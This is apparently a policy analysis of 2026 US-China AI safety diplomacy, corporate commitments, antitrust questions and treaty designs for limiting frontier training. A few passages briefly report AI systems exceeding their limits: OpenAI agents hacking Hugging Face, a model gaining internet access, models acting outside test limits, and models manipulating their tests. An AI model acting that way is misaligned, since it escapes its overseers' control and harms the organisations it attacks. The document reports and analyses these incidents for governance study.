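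Officials on each side then described the deal's limits to their own audiences. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry said it would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Within a week, Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

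### An incident channel without a list of incidents

An incident channel requires very little of either country, which helps explain why they agreed on it so quickly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it does not depend on strategic trust, only on recognition that both countries are vulnerable. It could help most in the first hours of a crisis, when officials cannot tell an accident from an attack.

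Using the channel may be harder than agreeing to it. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Pentagon said that Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Telephone lines existed both times, but a government that is angry or does not yet know what happened may prefer not to answer.

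The September announcement also left out details that would matter in a crisis. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments may have settled these points privately. If they have not, an official who receives an ambiguous warning will have to improvise a response.

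### Shenzhen and the missing November round

On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

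Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump listed super intelligence, energy and farm products as areas for cooperation. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this is doubtful, because the Chinese government would have had good reason to announce them if it wanted to look responsible about AI.

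It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Officials could count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had linked the two, but neither Xinhua nor Ng describes a session of AI specialists there. Four days after the summit, the think tank Brookings held an online discussion of the dialogue's future. Its notice for the event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), does not mention a November round either, though an unpublicized meeting remains possible.

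Domestic politics may explain why there was so little progress on AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. A farm deal could also help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, whereas an incident-classification protocol would bring him little support from voters.

### Which words predicted conduct

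| Statement | Conduct by early December |
|---|---|
| Bessent, May: a protocol against misuse will follow | The countries announced a dialogue and a channel, but no protocol |
| Bessent, 20 September: the countries should exchange incident notices | Both governments agreed in principle within a week |
| Trump, 22 September: no global control of AI | The United States accepted no international limit |
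| Trump, 24 September: leave AI exactly where it is | The White House announced the channel the next day |
| Both governments, September: another round by November | Unconfirmed |
| Xi, September and November: keep AI under human control | Compatible with nearly any policy |

Trump's broad refusals predicted what the deal would leave out but were a poor guide to whether there would be one. He could approve a private line to Beijing without contradicting his UN speech, because such a line is not global governance. Bessent's specific proposals predicted what the two sides would discuss, but they went further than what was delivered. Xi's statements were the most cooperative but the least informative. As Roytburg observes, they closely resembled what other speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier, and a government could say the same things whether or not it planned to restrain its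 developers.

Matching announcements were more reliable than one-sided ones. Washington and Beijing each announced the channel and the dialogue, so both would look bad if they abandoned them. Only Washington mentioned the May protocol, and it faded away. This was one negotiation over six months, and some of the most important evidence may still be secret, so these are rules of thumb at best. Actions that require a state to give something up are better evidence than any statement. The clearest such action in the week of the Shenzhen summit was a new American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to chips abroad.

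### What companies promised at Seoul

Companies have made more specific safety promises than governments. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the number later rose to 20. The signatories included the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, although China's government did not sign the Seoul texts. DeepSeek did not sign the commitments, but it was among 17 Chinese companies that made similar promises through an industry association that December.

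Each Seoul signatory was due to publish a safety framework, with its own limits on risk, before the Paris summit in February 2025. Twelve eventually had frameworks that outsiders could assess. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored these between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not say at what level of capability the company would stop development, although stopping was the signatories' boldest promise. The criteria are demanding and the commitments did not require companies to meet all of them, so a low score is stronger evidence of a weak plan than of a broken promise.

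In a second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on whether they had kept eight promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could grade only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would have scored zero. Companies also have some reason to keep their security private. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check these promises than that companies ignored them.

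Vague wording makes breaches hard to prove. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Companies pledged transparency in the Seoul text, but it sets no deadline for providing it after a release.

Companies have also loosened their promises as competition has grown. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Players in an assurance game behave this way when they lose confidence that the others will cooperate. A company's promise to hold back even if its rivals don't is least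 reliable when the temptation to race is strongest, which is also when others most need to rely on it.

### New promises in the autumn of 2026

On 23 September, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for help. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

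Amodei and Altman had a commercial interest in these requests. Roytburg points out that the best-funded companies could most easily meet the testing rules that the two men wanted. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, safeguards on closed American models stopped Hugging Face's staff from using them for defence, so the staff used an open Chinese model. Amodei's and Altman's commercial interest does not make their proposals wrong, but governments should get advice on the details from people who do not sell closed models.

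Trump has refused to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety and chosen a domestic alternative. At the start of October he announced a voluntary accord, signed by the leaders of six major American technology companies, to address concerns about AI (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Such an accord lets a president respond to public worry without conceding anything to a foreign government. But it places no duty on Chinese developers and gives Beijing no new way to check what American developers do.

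On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the French government's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

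The list of signatories is odd because it includes several of the most important companies but neither of the two most important governments. President Emmanuel Macron had tried this format before with the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity, which attracted Microsoft, Google and Facebook but not the United States, Russia or China. The United States joined three years later, under a new president. Missing governments could also join the AI text later, but frontier AI can change a lot in three years, and the phrase "where appropriate" would let a new signatory join without changing anything.

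### What companies and states need from each other

A company does not need its government's help to delay a model, publish its test results, invite outside testers, warn a competitor about a flaw or stop training. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause was under way when Altman spoke to the Security Council, so his claim there had some substance. But a company gives up much less by pausing for 11 days after an accident than by starting an open-ended pause that lets competitors catch up.

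No company can bind its rivals, inspect a foreign data centre or punish those who break an agreement. It may also be unable to keep its own promises if its government objects. The US order of June 2026 would have barred British government testers from Anthropic's two most advanced models. If the US government issued another such order, a company that had promised outside testing under the Paris Call might be unable to keep that promise without breaking the law.

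Governments depend on companies just as heavily. Officials usually learn of an accident inside a laboratory from the laboratory itself, so the new line between Washington and Beijing depends on what companies report. If a company noticed 80% of dangerous incidents and promptly reported 60% of those to its government, and the government passed on half of what it heard, the rival would be warned of 24% of incidents. A law that raised prompt reporting to 90% would increase this to 36% without further negotiation. Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a missing element of the proposed channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage whatever the two governments agreed.

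China's government can probably compel its companies to report accidents more easily than Washington can, but in both countries an engineer who expects punishment for an accident has a strong reason to hide it. Rules that protect people who report promptly, as many countries have for airline crews, would help in either system.

### Can companies legally slow down together?

Each AI company might be willing to slow down if its competitors did, but an agreement among them to do so would be risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release fewer or weaker products resembles the way a cartel limits supply to raise prices. A company may still decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects others to follow.

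On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, since executives who share a worry may say similar things without coordinating. American law also generally protects companies that ask their own government for regulation, even if it would reduce competition. That protection is less certain for an appeal to the UN Security Council.

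A good motive would probably not make a real agreement between AI companies legal. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive price bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that their case is different because shared testing standards make a better product possible, though that argument would work better for a common test than for a common pause.

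Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right about different activities, since companies can already exchange information on dangerous flaws at fairly low legal risk, but a joint halt to training would be much harder to defend. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption broad enough to cover a pause could also cover an agreement to keep out new competitors.

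Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can already sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials attend the meetings and limit what the companies may discuss. An AI safety agreement of this kind would cover only companies that chose to join, and Chinese developers would have no reason to slow down with them unless Beijing had made a matching promise.

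## Agreements designed for unequal and unwilling parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with reluctant states, poor states and states that did not join. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam before scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries used most of these chemicals, and poorer ones expected their own use to grow. Any country that kept selling them while others stopped could hope to gain customers.

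### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could postpone every cut by ten years. That was not enough for China and India, which wanted help paying to switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for this purpose. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor members have equal numbers of seats on the committee that spends the money.

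Trade restrictions put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later extended the ban to some products containing them. A non-member could keep trading if it showed that it complied with the treaty's limits. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. Taiwan was not allowed to join but followed the rules voluntarily.

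The treaty also protected countries that ratified early from having to make cuts while most of the market made none. It took effect only once at least 11 parties, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it.

Every UN member has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty did not cause all of this progress, since many of the early cuts came before ratification.

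Members also handled a serious failure well. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline to end production. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals while donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000. Scientists took longer to find a later breach. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced about half the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

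### Why AI is harder

Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, often to the same customers, but a state that gives up frontier training has no comparable substitute. CFCs also gave no country power over a rival, and an American government analysis estimated at the time that cuts would benefit Americans far more than they cost, even if no other country took part. So the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, whereas many of its officials think it is in one over AI.

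Fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. Similarly, few companies train frontier AI models, and even fewer make advanced chips. But once a model is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a factory has to make each new tonne of CFCs.

The damage from CFCs was also easy to see after researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists some visible warnings about AI from the summer of 2026, when American models, and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the limits of their tests. But these incidents have not settled the argument about how dangerous AI is. Unlike CFC emissions, secret training also leaves no trace in the air that foreign scientists can measure.

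Some of the treaty's terms would suit AI better than others. A fund could pay for evaluators, and poorer states could have extra time to set up reporting systems. But a ten-year delay would defeat a limit on frontier training, because developers could move to countries not yet bound by it. Trade limits would work only on states that need to import chips.

### Four designs and one imagined world

Most proposals for AI agreements follow one of four designs. This section compares them using a hypothetical world in which state A holds 50% of the compute used for frontier AI and is willing to limit training. State B holds 35% and refuses. A third state hosts 5% in rented data centres that its officials cannot inspect. The remaining 10% is spread among other countries, sixty of which have nobody who can evaluate a model.

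| Design | Who must join | Treatment of outsiders | Main weakness in this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement, extended to others | Both leaders | No advanced chips, and in one version force as a last resort | B's refusal prevents it from starting |
| Universal framework | Ideally every state | Persuasion and aid | B can stay out or insist on weak terms |
| Linked coalitions | Whoever is willing | They can adopt the standards later | B keeps training |
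| Narrow agreement | States that can cause or prevent one particular harm | Usually nothing | The race continues |

### A deal between the two leaders

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft of a two-leader deal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

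The proposed treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by about two thirds a year.

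The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that could later admit other states. Only members could operate large clusters of AI chips. Any member could take "protective actions", including sabotage and air strikes, against a state that seemed about to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. Members should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first.

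The council's rules are a weak point. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites would need both governments' agreement, so each could block an inspection of itself. Each could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft makes up for this by protecting both countries' spying and by letting a member take protective action without the council's approval, but between the United States and China such action would mean one nuclear power attacking another.

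In the imagined world, the council would have only one member if B refused to join. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. If B did join, the other states' lack of capacity would matter much less, because foreign inspectors would check the host's data centres and a central technical body would review large training runs for everyone.

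Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, also starts with the United States and China. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides could audit.

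Unlike the draft treaty, Plan A would let companies keep training stronger models, under a ceiling that both countries would raise together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, says progress would pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Those systems would then work on making more powerful AI safe. The planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

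Other countries would join later as observers with little real voting power, in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" and says the important chip firms are in the United States, China or client states on "very short leashes". This underestimates suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, which did not sign the recent American-led declaration on AI supply chains.

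*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how each government could see and destroy the other's compute, but lacks procedures for making joint decisions. Without such procedures, a government that wanted to raise the ceiling on capabilities, for example, might not wait indefinitely for one that did not.

Plan A also assumes away much of the problem of an unwilling leader by stipulating that the United States makes wise choices while other countries follow their own interests. It predicts that China would agree partly because China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. But for the same reason, an American government that cares about relative gains would probably refuse. So if B is in the lead, Plan A offers no way to persuade it, except perhaps a frightening accident.

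### A framework for everyone

UN Secretary-General António Guterres prefers to include every state from the start. In November 2026 he called for a global framework within a year, and asked for independent oversight and openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The day after his call, Guterres told the Security Council that the work should include common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of these reports mentions a limit on training.

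Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The American position may be the greatest obstacle, but it has changed before. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that the United States endorsed AI principles at the OECD in 2019, during Trump's first term, and later led a UN resolution on AI under President Biden.

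A universal framework would help the sixty states most, because they could use common tests and ask for aid. The host could get help training inspectors. But slow progress under Resolution 1540, the Security Council's rule on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, suggests that the training could take many years, and developers could use the host's data centres in the meantime. B could stay out, or join and insist on terms that required nothing new. A would then have to choose between a weak agreement with B and a stronger one without it.

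### Coalitions that share standards

The "Dialogue of Dialogues", a proposal from the UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, would let smaller groups of governments, companies and researchers work on a particular problem, such as detecting deepfakes, without waiting for everyone to join. A UN hub would connect the groups. Chatham House sees common test methods as the main benefit, because they would let a developer show that it met several countries' rules without paying for a separate certificate in each.

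The savings give companies a reason to support the arrangement even if a great power ignores it. B's developers might also adopt the standards to sell in member countries, as foreign firms do under the EU's AI Act. The sixty states could accept tests done elsewhere, and the host could hire coalition-approved auditors. But none of this would restrict what B's developers did with a model they kept in-house. Chatham House accepts that the approach cannot bind the United States or China, and warns that poorly designed coalitions could divide the rules further. More than 40 types of AI governance instrument already exist.

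### Agreements on one danger

A state that refuses to slow AI development may still want to know when a rival has an accident. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings on a narrow range of subjects, including shared definitions and routine exchanges about risks. Their model is a 1998 US-China agreement on safety at sea. That precedent is useful but fragile. China cancelled meetings under the agreement in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

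A ban on AI-made biological weapons, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested, would be easy to support because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make biological weapons by any method. A new agreement would add to the convention only if it created practical duties. For example, states could require developers to test whether a model helps people make pathogens, and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Governments could check the suppliers by placing disguised test orders. The agreement would need to include every country with a frontier developer or a significant DNA supplier, which is far fewer than the 193 UN member states.

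B could join either agreement without giving up its lead. The host would have little to report until someone could inspect its data centres, but the sixty states could at least name a contact and receive warnings.

### Promises that depend on others

A conditional commitment binds a state only if others act too. Treaties usually do this with a minimum-participation clause like the Montreal Protocol's, which delays all obligations until enough states have joined.

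Suppose each of ten states can restrain itself, which lowers its own payoff by 3 but adds 1 to the payoff of all ten, including itself. A state that restrains itself alone loses 2, so none does. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets *k* − 3 and each of the others gets *k*.

If the treaty takes effect with four members, those four get 1 each while the outsiders get 4. A fifth state would get 2 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it doesn't join. If the treaty needs all ten, every state gets 7 if they all join and 0 if any refuses. Requiring all ten makes free riding impossible, but it also lets a single government block the treaty.

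If each state has an independent 5% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, there is a 60% chance that all ten will be willing and a 91% chance that at least nine will. Lowering the requirement from ten to nine lets one state free ride, but raises the average expected payoff from 4.2 to 5.8. The Montreal Protocol used two other measures that help, a penalty on outsiders and a payment to members. Either one makes joining better than free riding if it exceeds 2.

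A treaty's rules for taking effect also matter. The Kyoto climate agreement needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including enough rich countries to cover 55% of rich countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out, this let Russia decide whether the agreement took effect. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests needs 44 named states to ratify it, and 30 years later it is still not in force.

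An agreement to limit AI training should probably take effect once its members hold a set share of the world's compute, rather than once a set number of countries have joined. The United States has about 75% of leading supercomputer capacity and China has about 15%, so a threshold above 85% would require both to join. A threshold of 70% would let the United States and a few allies start without China, although they might not want to.

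A state can also make a conditional promise without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons and invited Moscow to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. In the imagined world, A could promise to stay below a training limit for as long as B did. B might accept this in practice while refusing to sign anything, but A would still need a way to check whether B was staying below the limit.

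### How an agreement ends

States are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a compute limit that NATO members and China have accepted, while some less capable states remain outside. The paper surveys treaties on weapons, climate and ozone and finds none that specifies what conditions in the world would end all its limits. The treaties mainly cover how one member may leave.

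The table gives some of Finke's ratings of the conditions for relaxing an AI limit. "Accuracy" means how well a condition reflects whether the danger has fallen.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
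| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |

A fixed end date for the limit is easy to check but isn't tied to safety, and developers could spend the period preparing to race when it ends. A run without accidents may only show that the limit is working, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident deliberately. Safety progress is the most relevant condition, but experts don't yet agree on how much would be enough.

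Finke therefore suggests postponing that question. The limit would take effect immediately and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. The 1985 ozone convention also postponed the hardest decisions, but it left countries free to keep polluting in the meantime.

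This favors members that want the limit to end, because they can reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. The draft superintelligence treaty instead favors those that want limits to continue. It has no end date, and both leaders would have to agree to relax its limits, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. A government that thought it was behind might prefer the first arrangement, since the second could leave it behind for good.

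The two proposals also differ on how easily a state may leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If an outsider began building one, a member could give notice and be free to respond by the time the data centre opened. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice and would require the departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. The state could still face protective actions afterwards.

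A short notice period for withdrawal helps members respond to an outsider, but it protects them less from each other than a long one would. A treaty could perhaps set a short period when inspectors confirm an outside threat and a long one otherwise. Very strict exit terms may also stop a government from joining, or lead one that wants to leave to cheat instead. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

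### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the United States and China could make an agreement without trusting each other. Wagman says they only need to agree on which catastrophes neither wants, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself, even if they don't share values or agree on surveillance and military AI.

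The two governments would choose warning signs in advance, which could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, developers would slow or pause particular kinds of work before anyone reached the dangerous capability. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim would be to make cheating risky and costly enough that complying is the better choice.

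This avoids negotiating a permanent speed limit, and it fits the history of arms control, in which rivals have kept limits they could check. But most of these signs would appear inside a laboratory, where each government would depend on tests run by the other side. Chip use is the only sign that outsiders might measure, and it is the least directly connected to danger. The rivals would need some confidence in the evaluators, even if they did not trust each other. They would also need to agree on what counts as a warning before either had a model that triggered it.

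### Should members punish outsiders?

Scher and colleagues argue that penalties are justified because superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

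One legal objection is that a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. Members of the draft treaty would agree not to treat protective actions as aggression, but non-members would have made no such promise. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run would be hard to classify as an armed attack.

Force may also backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that Iraq responded by starting a more determined and secret weapons programme. The threat of force would also be uneven, since states would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed B, while the host could be an easy target. Neither bombing nor sanctions would solve the host's problem, which is a lack of inspectors.

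Gentler pressure can still be effective. The Financial Action Task Force reviews how well countries control money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. It has about 40 members but assesses many more countries. Its standards are not legally binding, but a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund estimated that being listed reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries can get off the list by fixing the problems, which suits a state that is trying to improve. But the task force has never listed the United States or China, and smaller states complain that others wrote the rules.

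The Montreal Protocol's exception for non-members that obeyed its rules would be worth copying. Under a similar AI rule, a country that refused to sign but let inspectors in could keep buying chips. The draft treaty generally denies chips to non-members, although its drafters suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, like the one that lets nuclear inspectors work there. A general exception would put pressure on states that refuse to follow the rules, rather than on every state that has not signed.

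### Few parties or many

Two governments can negotiate faster and keep more secrets than 193 can. If each party had an independent 5% chance of refusing, two parties would both be willing about 90% of the time, while ten would all be willing about 60% of the time. Two parties can also change a technical limit in days, which may be essential when models improve every few months.

But the countries outside a two-party deal still have to cooperate with it. Customs officers would need to stop chip smuggling, and host countries would need to admit inspectors. Guterres told the Security Council that most states have had little say in the AI that will shape their futures. Many of them already suspect that safety rules protect the leading AI powers, and they might enforce the deal half-heartedly. In one compromise, based on the Montreal fund, the United States and China could set the training limit,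 while poorer states would have an equal vote on how to spend the money and distribute the benefits.

Havens also become more dangerous with time. Suppose a prohibited training run needs 100,000 chips when an agreement begins, and a state outside the agreement has 5,000. If better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed by two thirds a year, the same run will need about 11,000 chips after two years and 3,700 after three. The outside state could do the run after about two years and nine months without buying any more chips. A ban on research might slow this progress, but it would be very hard to enforce in countries that had not joined. An agreement between the two leaders could therefore start without the outside state, but it would need inspectors in that state's data centres within a few years.
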